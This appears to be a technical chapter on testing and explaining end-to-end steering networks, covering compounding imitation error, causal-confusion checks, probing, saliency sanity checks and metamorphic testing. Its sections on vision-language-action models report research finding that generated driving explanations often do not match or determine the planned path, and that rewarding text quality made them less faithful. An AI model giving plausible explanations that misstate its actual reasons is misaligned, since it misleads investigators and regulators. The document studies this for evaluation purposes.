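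Manufacturers can do much of this training in simulation. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports an experiment with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulated scenes reconstructed from recordings. Five rounds of closed-loop training raised openpilot's score by 0.142 (interval 0.107 to 0.176) compared with further training on recordings alone. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The training improved steering, but keeping a safe distance still depended on the original model's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a rule that used that estimate.

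Both bounds are worst cases, so neither can be used to predict how often a real car will leave its lane. In ordinary lane keeping, a small error usually leaves the car in a position the model can handle. The bounds also require each decision to be either right or wrong, but a steering command is a number that almost never equals the human's exactly. Engineers would have to choose a tolerance before they could measure ε, and a looser tolerance would give a lower ε for the same model.

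Later papers have proved both better and worse results for how fast the error grows. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the error of plain imitation can grow linearly with T, the length of the drive, if training uses an error measure called the logarithmic loss and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, as human drivers' do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions can take any value, as steering can, the error can grow exponentially with T, even in some smooth, stable systems.

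*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the more favourable theory suits continuous control poorly, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth. It studies two other remedies, carrying out several planned actions in a row and collecting demonstrations that include deliberate disturbances. DAVE-2's sideways-shifted camera images served a similar purpose to these disturbances. For a safety case, these results are a strong reason to reject a low open-loop error as evidence that a car stays in its lane, but they do not provide a failure rate to use instead.

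### What Waymo did in ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) addresses both causal confusion and compounding error in a planner that Waymo trained on about 60 days of continuous driving. The planner's input is a drawing of the scene from above, showing the road, the route, traffic lights, other road users and a trail of the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. With this trail, a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down, and it would then never stop when it drove by itself. The researchers therefore erased the trail in half of the training examples, keeping only the car's current position.

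To teach recovery, they took recorded paths, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre along and across the road, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. They gave these altered paths a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to swerve. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so they added penalties to teach the network to avoid both. In the final version, they switched off the imitation part of the training for a random half of the examples, which left only the penalties.

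In one closed-loop test, the car approached a bend off-centre in 20 variations. The version trained without altered paths never recovered. With those paths added, the car recovered in the slower half of the cases, and the final version recovered in all of them. When a parked car stood in the way, the final version hit it in 10% of runs and every other version hit it in about half. Yet in an open-loop test on 10,000 examples of human driving, the simplest version had a lower error than the final one. Bansal and colleagues also drove a real car with the final version, but did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

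*Beyond Planning* (2026) found the same mismatch in one system. The variant trained to copy the expert's control inputs had the lowest open-loop error on those inputs but a significantly lower closed-loop driving score. That variant also lacked recovery examples, so copying may not explain the whole drop in driving score. When the researchers removed only the recovery examples, the open-loop results barely changed and the driving score fell, though the fall was not statistically significant.

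### Altering one cause at a time

The most direct check is to change only one feature of a scene and measure how the steering changes. Bansal and colleagues ran their network on 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in all of them. Adding or removing objects was easy because the network's input was a drawing. For a model that uses camera images, engineers have to edit the video, generate a matching pair of scenes or move real objects on a test track.

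For steering, they can express the result as a ratio:

influence of a cue = sideways shift of the planned path ÷ sideways shift of the cue

A model that steers purely by the lane has an influence of 1 for the lane and 0 for the tail lights ahead. If engineers move the lane lines and road edges 40 centimetres to the left and the path follows by 28, the lane's influence is 0.7. If they then move only the vehicle ahead by 40 centimetres and the path shifts by 12, the tail lights' influence is 0.3. If that ratio holds for larger shifts, a lorry that moves 3.5 metres across into an exit lane would shift the path sideways by 1.05 metres. The car in the motorway example had 0.8 metres free on each side, so it would cross the line.

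Engineers need control tests before they can trust such figures. An edited image may contain blurred edges or odd shadows that the model may react to. An edit of the same size to an irrelevant part of the scene, such as a distant hedge, shows how large that reaction is. If the model generates its paths partly at random, engineers have to use the same random values for both scenes or compare averages over many paths. They should also include a change that must alter the steering, such as a blocked lane, to confirm that the test can detect an effect.

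Removing a cue can give a misleading result when another cue carries the same information. If the lane lines are removed and the path stays the same, the model may have switched to the crash barrier, or it may never have used the lines. Engineers learn more by shifting the lines one way and the barrier the other, then checking which the path follows.

These tests check whether the steering depends on a particular cue across many scenes. A saliency map, or an explanation of one manoeuvre, can suggest which cue to test first. Tests with rain or image noise instead show when the steering fails.

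### Test data where the shortcut fails

Engineers can also search existing recordings for places where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. They list the signals that correlate with correct steering in the training data, such as the car's recent motion, the vehicle ahead and the indicator. For each signal they collect exceptions, such as the first second of a bend after a long straight, or a lorry ahead leaving the motorway when the car should stay on it. They then compare the model's error on these scenes with its error on similar scenes where the signal matches the correct steering.

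An average over all recordings can hide large errors in a small share of frames. If the path is off by 10 centimetres in 99% of frames and by one metre in the 1% where a bend begins, the average error is only 10.9 centimetres.

Another useful test is to score a model that has no camera input. If it does nearly as well as the real model, the test set cannot show whether the real model uses its camera. Much published research has this weakness. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues on nuScenes, in which open-loop scores stayed almost the same when they removed the perception input and kept the car's own motion data. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes this reliance on motion data as driving "by inertia" and attributes it to designs that give the planner direct access to that data. It proposes handling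 the scene and the car's motion in separate branches, and reports that this makes the planner much less reliant on motion data.

Newer models that combine vision and language vary in how much they rely on images. *PixelPilot* (2026) tested its model with one input hidden at a time. The model's error, measured as distance from the human path, was 0.71 with images only and 0.90 with motion data only. Two other models, OmniDrive and Imprompt-VLA, did substantially better with motion data alone than with images alone. PixelPilot's result is more reassuring, but its error was only 27% higher without any view of the road, which suggests that the test contains many scenes in which the car simply continues as before.

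*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) used a better-balanced set of 240 samples, split evenly among left turns, right turns and straight sections. Replacing the camera images with black frames increased the error at the end of the path much more than removing the navigation target did. The model evidently uses the camera, but the test cannot show whether it uses the road edge or the car in front, because a black frame removes both.

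Models that use language might learn another shortcut, linking a phrase such as "roadworks ahead" to a typical manoeuvre while making little use of where the cones stand. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that researchers do not yet know whether such models drive better because of causal reasoning or because of these shortcuts, and that standard driving scores cannot show which. A reasonable test would be to compare a model's steering in two scenes that fit the same description but require different paths.

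Some developers try to remove the confusion through training. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a module that represents typical driving contexts and uses them to correct for misleading associations. They report greater robustness on biased data and on noisy scenes designed to cause confusion. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only the confusions they built into it. A manufacturer that uses such a method still has to test for the shortcuts in its own recordings.

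### Probing the internal layers

A third check is to probe the network's internal activity. To probe for lane position, engineers freeze the trained network, run labelled images through it and record one layer's outputs. They then train a simple model, called a probe and usually linear, to predict the distance to the lane line from those outputs, and test it on roads that were not in its training data. If it predicts well, the layer contains information about lane position. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the lane position itself from almost any representation of the image.

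Researchers now probe driving models for much more than lanes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* looks for a model's plans for its own car and its predictions about surrounding vehicles, and links errors in those predictions to the planning. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a frozen model's representations of other road users, the car itself and the map for early signs of failure. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies probes to every part of small vision-language models, which helps locate where a detail is lost. It cites a 2024 comparison of two components that pass image features to a language model, neither of which preserved fine spatial detail. A steering model with such a component might describe a lane correctly in words but miss a 20-centimetre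 difference in position that matters for steering.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to steer. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) makes this point about probing in general.

To test whether the steering uses the lane position that a probe reads from a layer, engineers change that layer's output. They use the probe to find the change that corresponds to a lane 30 centimetres further left, add it to the output and let the rest of the network run. The steering uses that information if the path moves about 30 centimetres, but mostly uses something else if the path moves only two. Engineers compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance may move the path.

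Probes find only what engineers decide to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a layer's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. People then try to work out what each feature represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies this method to a planner trained on 250,000 samples from a public Waymo dataset. The planner receives one front-camera image and 96 numbers describing the car's past motion, and it proposes 50 paths of five seconds each. A feature that appears to mean "bend ahead" might therefore come from the camera image or from motion data showing that the car is already turning. Engineers can check which by changing the image while holding the motion data constant.

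### What a negative result proves

One repeatable scene in which the path follows a lorry out of the lane refutes the claim that the model steers by the lane. Testing without finding such a scene supports the claim only for the cues, sizes of change and kinds of road that the engineers tried.

The number of scenes also limits what the test can show. ChauffeurNet passed all 20 of its stop-sign scenarios, but a network that failed in 14% of such situations would still pass 20 randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out a network that usually ignores stop signs, but not one that misses many of them.

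A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the layer may encode the lane position in a form that a linear model cannot read, or the network may encode it in another layer. If changing a signal in the network's internal activity does not change the path, the steering does not depend on that signal in the scenes tested, though it may depend on another copy of it elsewhere in the network.

Negative results also apply only to the network that was tested. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training examples. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason. The manufacturer therefore has to run these checks on the exact network it intends to install, and repeat them after retraining, even if the recordings have not changed.

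## Explaining why the vehicle steered as it did

Tests over many scenes can show which cues a steering model tends to use, but when one car swerves, an investigator needs to know what in that scene made the model turn the wheel. Engineers can mark the parts of the camera image that influenced the network most, look for a change to the scene that would have altered the steering, or have the model generate a reason in words. Each method can produce a convincing but wrong explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the steering. Nobody can judge that from the explanation alone, and people readily accept one that names a cue they would have used themselves.

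### How PilotNet's saliency map works

NVIDIA's engineers wanted to see which parts of the road PilotNet was using while it drove. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a saliency map simple enough to run on the test car's own computer.

Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a set of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. The early layers have fine grids and respond to simple patterns such as edges, while the later ones have coarse grids and respond to larger structures. The method works backwards from the last convolutional layer:

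1. Average the feature maps of each layer, which gives one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the last layer's grid to the size of the grid before it.
3. Multiply the two grids, position by position.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the next grid back and multiply again, until the result is as large as the camera image.
5. Rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and lay them over the image.

Enlarging the coarse grid spreads each of its values evenly over the patch of the finer grid from which the network calculated it. Multiplying the grids keeps only positions that are active at every level. Suppose a lane line has a value of 0.8 in the enlarged coarse grid and 0.5 in the finer grid, while an area of rough tarmac has values of 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.40 for the lane line and 0.09 for the tarmac. The rough texture strongly activates the early layer but barely appears in the map because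 the later layer hardly responds to it.

On a road with painted lanes, the map highlighted the lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line of a pedestrian crossing. Where there was no paint, it highlighted parked cars in one image and the grass verge in another. It also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the engineers knew, had never appeared in the training data.

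### What shifting the pixels showed

The engineers then checked whether the highlighted areas controlled the steering. They selected every pixel above a threshold and widened the selection by 30 pixels, a margin they chose by trial and error. They moved only the selected area sideways, then only the rest of the image, then the whole image, and recorded how PilotNet's output changed. Across a sample of 200 images, moving the selected area changed the median steering command in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the rest had a much smaller effect.

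This is better evidence than the pictures because the engineers changed the input and measured the result. If PilotNet had been steering by the skyline, moving the background would have changed the steering and shown that the map was wrong. Cutting and moving part of an image leaves artificial edges that a network might react to, but the images with a moved background had those edges too.

The experiment moved all the selected objects together, so if the map highlights both the lane lines and the lorry ahead, the result doesn't show which of them the network follows. The 30-pixel margin also includes whatever lies beside the highlighted objects. The median over 200 images describes the typical scene, which is unlikely to be one in which the car swerved, and the map could be badly wrong in 20 of the images without changing the median much.

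The map also leaves out the three fully connected layers that turn visual patterns into a steering command, because its calculation starts at the last convolutional layer. If an engineer reversed the sign of the final output, the car would steer right where it had steered left, but the map would stay the same. An investigator can use the map to see where the network found strong patterns, but not which way each pattern pushed the steering.

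### Sanity checks

A saliency map that depends on what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and redrew the map after each step. For Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in photographs, they did this in 17 stages.

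The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly, passed because its map was clearly different once the weights were random. So did GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values along the way, gave almost the same map for the trained and randomized networks, as did its combination with GradCAM. The widely used Integrated Gradients and one other method gave maps that still looked right, but the signs of their values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the output, almost immediately lost any relation to the original signs.

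In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit when applied to one of these networks.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network, and found them strikingly similar. This is worrying for anyone assessing steering models, because the strongest edges in a road scene are often the lane lines, the kerb and the outlines of other cars, which a good driver also steers by. A map that resembles an edge detector's output would therefore look reassuring for almost any steering network, including a bad one.

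PilotNet's method was not among those they tested. It would fail the first steps of the randomisation test because its map doesn't use the fully connected layers, so scrambling them cannot change the map. Scrambling the convolutional layers would change it, but perhaps not very visibly, because random filters also respond to edges. The pixel-shifting experiment supports the method, and the methods that failed had no such evidence, but it covered only one trained network. A manufacturer that uses the method on a newer model should repeat both tests, which take little time.

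*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the randomisation test's outcome depends on the task. It uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the correct label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task.

The objection also suggests a stricter test for steering models, in which engineers know what the map should highlight. They could train a copy of the network on recordings in which a small coloured square determines the steering, and check whether the map highlights the square. If it doesn't, the method is unlikely to reveal cues the engineers don't know about.

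### The smallest change that alters the steering

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the scene that would have led to different driving. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of asking how a scene would have to differ for the car to drive on instead of stopping. Researchers usually look for the smallest such change. Much of their work concerns the choice between stopping and going, where the output flips from one to the other. Steering varies continuously, so an investigator has to choose a threshold first:

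find the smallest change from scene x to scene x′ such that |path(x′) − path(x)| ≥ δ

Here δ might be half a metre of sideways movement. With a lower threshold, trivial changes would count as causes.

The smallest change to an image that alters a network's output can be one that means nothing to a person. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out that, of the changes that flip a traffic-sign prediction to "go", a change to the sign's content reveals far more about the cause than others do. Researchers therefore allow only realistic changes. The STEEX method alters the appearance of a scene but keeps its layout. Its successor, OCTET, can also move objects, which makes it more suitable for steering, where the position of a parked van matters more than its colour.

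Even a realistic edit can be hard to interpret. *SAFE* (2023) uses a saliency map to decide where to alter the image. In one scene, fading out the vehicle ahead changed the decision from "stop" to "go", which is a clear result. In another, the method faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and also turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The paper takes its examples as a sign that the network had learned relevant features, but in the second scene the green light alone might have been enough to change the decision.

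*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST, removed one object at a time from real camera footage. The models it tested, including Alpamayo-R1, generate a reason before they plan a path. For each scene, the researchers took the object that the model's text gave as the reason and erased it from every frame and camera in which it appeared. Five people rated the results of three erasing programs on a scale of 1 to 5. The best program scored 4.61 and the others 3.40 and 3.65, mainly because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. Otherwise, a model could still react to the red glow of an erased car. The final set had 164 erased objects for Alpamayo-R1, 157 for its successor Alpamayo 1.5 and 104 for AutoVLA, a research model.

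In all these scenes, the models' explanations no longer included the erased object, but the planned path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original explanation was that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left of its lane. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to a nudge to the left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same, so the truck was probably not the reason for that path.

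Developers can also ask a model a what-if question. One question in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) is whether a car going straight at about 21 km/h could have continued without steering if a parked truck opposite had drifted half a lane towards the centre line. The model has to answer yes or no and give a path for that situation, so the test can reveal when a model answers "no" but plans a straight line. However, the truck moves only in the wording of the question, so a consistent answer doesn't show what the car would do if the truck moved in the camera image.

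A separate program that explains the driving is even less reliable. The explainer in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) predicts what a car is doing and generates a reason and a counterfactual in words. It predicted the action correctly in 75% of test cases and did better on stopping and moving than on other actions. In one example, it classed a right lane change as moving forward. An investigator can't use a reason given for the wrong manoeuvre, and steering matters most in lane changes.

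### Explanations in words

The training text for such explanations originally came from people who watched recorded drives and wrote down what the driver was doing and why, as in the 2018 dataset BDD-X. These annotators were not the drivers, so they had to infer the reasons.

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises later datasets for vague advice such as being cautious, superficial reasons such as sunny weather, and causes that had not yet happened when the driver acted. NVIDIA's labelling procedure is designed to prevent all three. It starts from a moment about half a second before the car begins to react. The annotator first sees only the two seconds before that moment and lists what might matter, such as a cyclist or a closed lane. The annotator then sees the next six seconds, picks the driving decision from a fixed list (such as a lane change or a nudge within the lane) and explains it using only items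 from the first list. AI models such as GPT-5 did most of the labelling in a similar way, and people checked about a tenth of the labels. GPT-5 also graded the labels and agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time.

This careful labelling produces better descriptions of driving, but the annotator still has to infer the driver's reason from the video. A driver may have moved left because of a pothole that the camera barely shows, while the annotator notices a parked van and records that as the reason. Training on these labels teaches the model to generate the reason an observer would find most convincing, and no step in the labelling examines what the network itself responds to.

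NVIDIA's rule for checking whether the text matches the path compares simple motions. A program converts the planned path into a sequence of them, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text. If they match in both steering and speed, the score is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Text that the program cannot interpret also scores 0. NVIDIA compared a small model trained only by imitation with three versions trained on different rewards:

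| Training | Grade for the text (0 to 5) | Agreement of text and path | Average distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for good text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for good text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| The same, with a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

In the second row, NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the text, and the explanations improved by almost half while their agreement with the driving fell. Someone who judged the model by its explanations would have trusted it more, even though they described the car's behavior less accurately. Rewarding agreement corrected this, although about one explanation in six still did not match the path.

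Such rules work only for simple manoeuvres. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that explanations often describe a manoeuvre relative to the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check "pull in behind the white van" against the path, a program also needs the van's position.

### Agreement is not faithfulness

The text and the path can agree even if the text has no influence on the steering. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that Alpamayo's path decoder receives the model's internal representation of the images, the car's past motion and the generated text. The decoder can therefore work out a path from the images alone. If the text also comes from the images, the two will usually match because they share a source. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, concludes that in some designs the text may explain the action after the fact.

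Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, show formally that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Under their strict definition, the text determines the path only if changing the text changes the path accordingly:

P(path | do(text = "turn right"), scene) must produce a right turn

This must hold even if the model originally wrote "keep lane" and the images show a straight road, because under the definition the images can affect the steering only through the text.

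The KAIST researchers ran this kind of test on four models. They replaced the model's own text with an altered version, kept the images the same, and measured how far the path moved on average. Any new wording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows three of the four models. Its second column shows how often the left or right direction in the unaltered text matched the side on which the path ended.

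| Model | Direction matched | Another scene's decision inserted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text matched its path 93% of the time, but replacing the decision stated in the text with one from another scene moved the path only a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. Deleting the text moved the path by 45 centimetres. The path apparently depends on some text being present, but only slightly on what the text means. An assessor who measured only how often the text and path agreed would rate AutoVLA's explanations highly, but would be wrong to treat them as the reason for its steering.

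Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse. The content of its text affects the path, at most about a fifth as much as the cameras do, but the stated direction matched the path less than half the time. That last result needs some caution because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane by then, or further right if the road bends that way. NVIDIA's rule, which compares the motions along the path, is a fairer measure of agreement. The Alpamayo-R1 version in the study had also not had the training that rewards agreement. Neither reservation affects the results for altered text, because those compare two paths from the same model in the same scene.

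Foutter and colleagues used a different method and found a similarly loose connection between a model's explanation and its planned path. A person compared explanations from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The later model often planned a better path even when its explanation had not changed or had become worse. The researchers then trained a separate critic to check each link from the scene through the explanation to the path, and used its scores as a reward. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over training for agreement alone. On artificially edited rare scenes, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading existing model. The second figure is more persuasive because it comes from altering the scene rather than from a critic's scores of the text.

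Complete faithfulness in the strict sense may not be desirable. If the text leaves out a cyclist whom the cameras show clearly, a path decoder that uses the images may still steer around her, while one that depends entirely on the text will not. A manufacturer may reasonably prefer the safer design and accept that its text is only a commentary. It should then not present the text to a passenger, an authority or a court as the reason the car steered as it did.

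### An unexplained swerve

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling at 80 km/h in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. Within two seconds it moves 0.9 metres to the left, crossing the lane line by 10 centimetres, and then returns. Nobody is hurt. The video shows a lorry in the lane to the car's right and the dark diagonal shadow of a sign gantry across the road ahead.

The investigator should first find out whether the steering model caused the movement at all. If the planned path was straight, the cause may be the controller, the steering motor or a gust of wind, and no explanation of the network will help. If the path itself veered left, the investigator has to reproduce the decision, which requires:

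- the images in the form in which the network received them, with their times and the camera calibration;
- the other inputs, such as the car's recent motion and the route instruction;
- the exact version of the model, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, and of the software that prepares the images;
- the random values, if the model uses any to generate its paths;
- the planned path, any correction by a runtime monitor, and the steering angle that resulted.

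The investigator then runs the same inputs through the same model. If the new path differs from the recorded one by more than a centimetre or two, the record is incomplete, and any further experiment would explain a different decision from the one the vehicle made. Compressed video can cause such a difference because compression changes the pixels. If only the random values are missing, the investigator can run the scene 1,000 times. If 30 of the paths veer left, the model swerves 3% of the time in that scene, and the investigator has to find out which edits raise or lower that share.

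Suppose the replay reproduces the swerve exactly. The results might then look like this:

| Method | Result | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Highlights the lorry, the gantry's shadow and both lane lines | Which objects to test first |
| Erase the lorry | Path still moves 0.85 m left | The lorry alone did not cause the swerve |
| Erase the gantry's shadow | Path moves 0.10 m left | Without the shadow, the car stays in its lane |
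| Darken a similar strip of the verge | Path moves 0.88 m left | Editing the image has little effect in itself |
| Read the model's text | "Nudge left to give the lorry more room" | Plausible, but the edits contradict it |
| Change the text to "keep lane" | Path moves 0.80 m left | The path depends little on the text |

The text could easily have ended the investigation, because it matches the path, it mentions a real object, and careful drivers do move away from lorries. The manufacturer might then have collected more recordings of lorries without fixing the fault.

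The lorry might still have contributed. To find out, the investigator has to erase the lorry and the shadow together, and also add the shadow to a similar scene without a lorry. If the shadow causes a swerve only when a lorry is present, both are part of the cause. If erasing either one had left the swerve unchanged but erasing both had stopped it, each would have been sufficient alone, and an investigator who tested only one object at a time would have wrongly ruled out both.

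All these edits should start with frames from before the swerve, because later frames already show the road from the car's displaced position. The investigator needs a closed-loop simulation to check that the car would have stayed in its lane without the shadow. The manufacturer has to go back to the training records to find out why the network reacts to diagonal shadows at all.

### What the recorders keep

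Existing UN rules would preserve little of the evidence needed to explain a steering decision. Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders in cars, which store a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash. An impact or airbag deployment triggers them, so a swerve without a collision may leave no record. Regulation No. 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, requires a log of events such as switching the system on, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres. The log helps to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but it doesn't contain the images the system used or the path it planned.

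UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), dated 15 May, suggested adding images to the data recorded under the new rules for automated driving systems. It would make an entry in the recorder table mandatory and specify that visual images cover the period from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The proposal was not binding, and manufacturers have to follow the table in the adopted text. But the interval would suit a model like Alpamayo-R1, which uses two seconds of past video, because an investigator could rerun every decision it made in the last five seconds before the event.

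With images alone, an investigator could see the gantry's shadow but could not replay the steering decision. To make a replay possible, the manufacturer also has to store the other items on the investigator's list, which take up far less space than video. It should also save a record whenever a car makes an unplanned crossing of a lane line, not only after an impact. Without such records, Japan's concern about finding the root cause of an accident would be justified even for a model that engineers could otherwise study in detail.

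### Whether approval should require an explanation

Some researchers want explanations to be part of approval. Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, report on AITHENA, an EU-funded project on explainable AI in vehicles. They argue that when an automated car makes an unforeseen decision in an emergency, regulators need to understand why, so they can hold somebody accountable and see how to correct the failure. They recommend mandatory documentation for every AI system in such vehicles, including the origin of the data, the explanation methods used and a ranking of the most influential inputs. They also object that Regulation No. 157 requires no specific validation of algorithms that learn.

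The opposing view is that an authority should judge a car by how it drives, as it does in the EU's scenario tests. An explanation of one manoeuvre doesn't reveal how often the car will leave its lane. NVIDIA's results also support the worry that manufacturers would meet a legal requirement with convincing text, since rewarding the text's quality made it a less accurate account of the driving. Wijbenga and colleagues concede that after-the-fact explanations may not fully reveal a model's logic. A ranking of influential inputs would meet their recommendation even if the method that produced it gives the same ranking for a network with random weights.

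Driving records are weaker evidence when a manufacturer has to show that it has repaired a fault. If cars meet a dangerous gantry shadow once per million kilometres, and the old model always swerved, cars running the retrained model would have to drive about 3 million kilometres before the manufacturer could be 95% sure that they had met such a shadow even once. An engineer who knows what caused the swerve can add the shadow to a thousand scenes and find out the same day whether the retrained model still swerves.

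That experiment is also a test of behaviour, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The most trustworthy evidence about why a car steered as it did comes from changing one thing and measuring the path, which does not require a readable account of the network's reasoning. An authority that requires manufacturers to reproduce recorded steering decisions could reasonably also require them to repeat those decisions with controlled changes. It could choose a few of the decisions itself, including some from a test track where its staff had planted the cause, and check whether the manufacturer identifies that cause. The manufacturer could support its answer with saliency maps and generated text if it also submits the results for randomised weights and altered text.

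## Searching for conditions that make the steering fail

The investigator in the last example learned about the gantry's shadow only because a car had already swerved at it. Manufacturers want to find such triggering conditions before their cars encounter them, so testers must search without knowing what they are looking for.

### Tests without a correct answer

Metamorphic testing runs the network on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as expected. For example, a tester might slightly darken a recorded camera image. No human drove with exactly that view, so there is no recorded steering angle to compare with. But the road is the same, so the network should steer almost as it did for the original image.

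Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this to three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity. They changed the brightness and contrast of recorded images, shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred them, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. An altered image passed if

(human's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × mean squared error on the original images

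The human's angle is the steering angle for the original image, and λ sets how strict the test is. Rotating the image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so for simple alterations the researchers counted errors only where the network's average error stayed close to its original value.

With λ = 5, the researchers found 6,339 errors, of which 4,448 involved fog and 741 rain. They looked through the images and judged 130 errors to be false alarms. Rambo accounted for 4,112 of the fog errors and Chauffeur for 650 of the rain errors, although the two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary images. When the researchers retrained Epoch with some of the altered images, its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

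The number of errors depends heavily on the tolerance. With λ = 1 the same tests give about 39,700 errors, and with λ = 10 about 3,500. The rule also allows worse networks larger errors, because the tolerance grows with a network's error on ordinary images. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06. If that figure uses the paper's steering scale, on which 1 means 25 degrees, λ = 5 allows an error of √0.3, or nearly 14 degrees. A network could pass and still steer off the road. A manufacturer should instead base the tolerance on the space the car has in its lane.

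Newer tools produce more realistic images and more varied relations. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses an image generator to alter scenes for a network with DAVE-2's design. In *AutoMT* (2025), language models write the relations, including some that require the steering to change, such as a left turn.

A relation is a small requirement, and it can be wrong. For example, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation that requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when the obstacle's speed changes. But a careful driver may well take a different path around a faster cyclist, so a network that violates this relation might be driving well.

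### Neuron coverage

To choose among the many possible combinations of alterations, DeepTest used a measure introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017):

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test image ÷ all neurons

DeepTest applied random pairs of alterations to images and kept the altered images that activated new neurons, on the theory that images which activate different neurons would also bring out different driving behaviour. A neuron counted as activated if its output, scaled relative to its layer, exceeded 0.2. Starting from 100 images, DeepTest raised the neuron coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing network from 46% to 88%.

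The evidence for using coverage to guide the search was mixed from the start. Coverage correlated strongly with the steering angle for Epoch (0.78) but only weakly for the other two networks (about −0.1). One of Rambo's three component networks reached 97% coverage on 100 unaltered images, so the search had almost no coverage left to gain.

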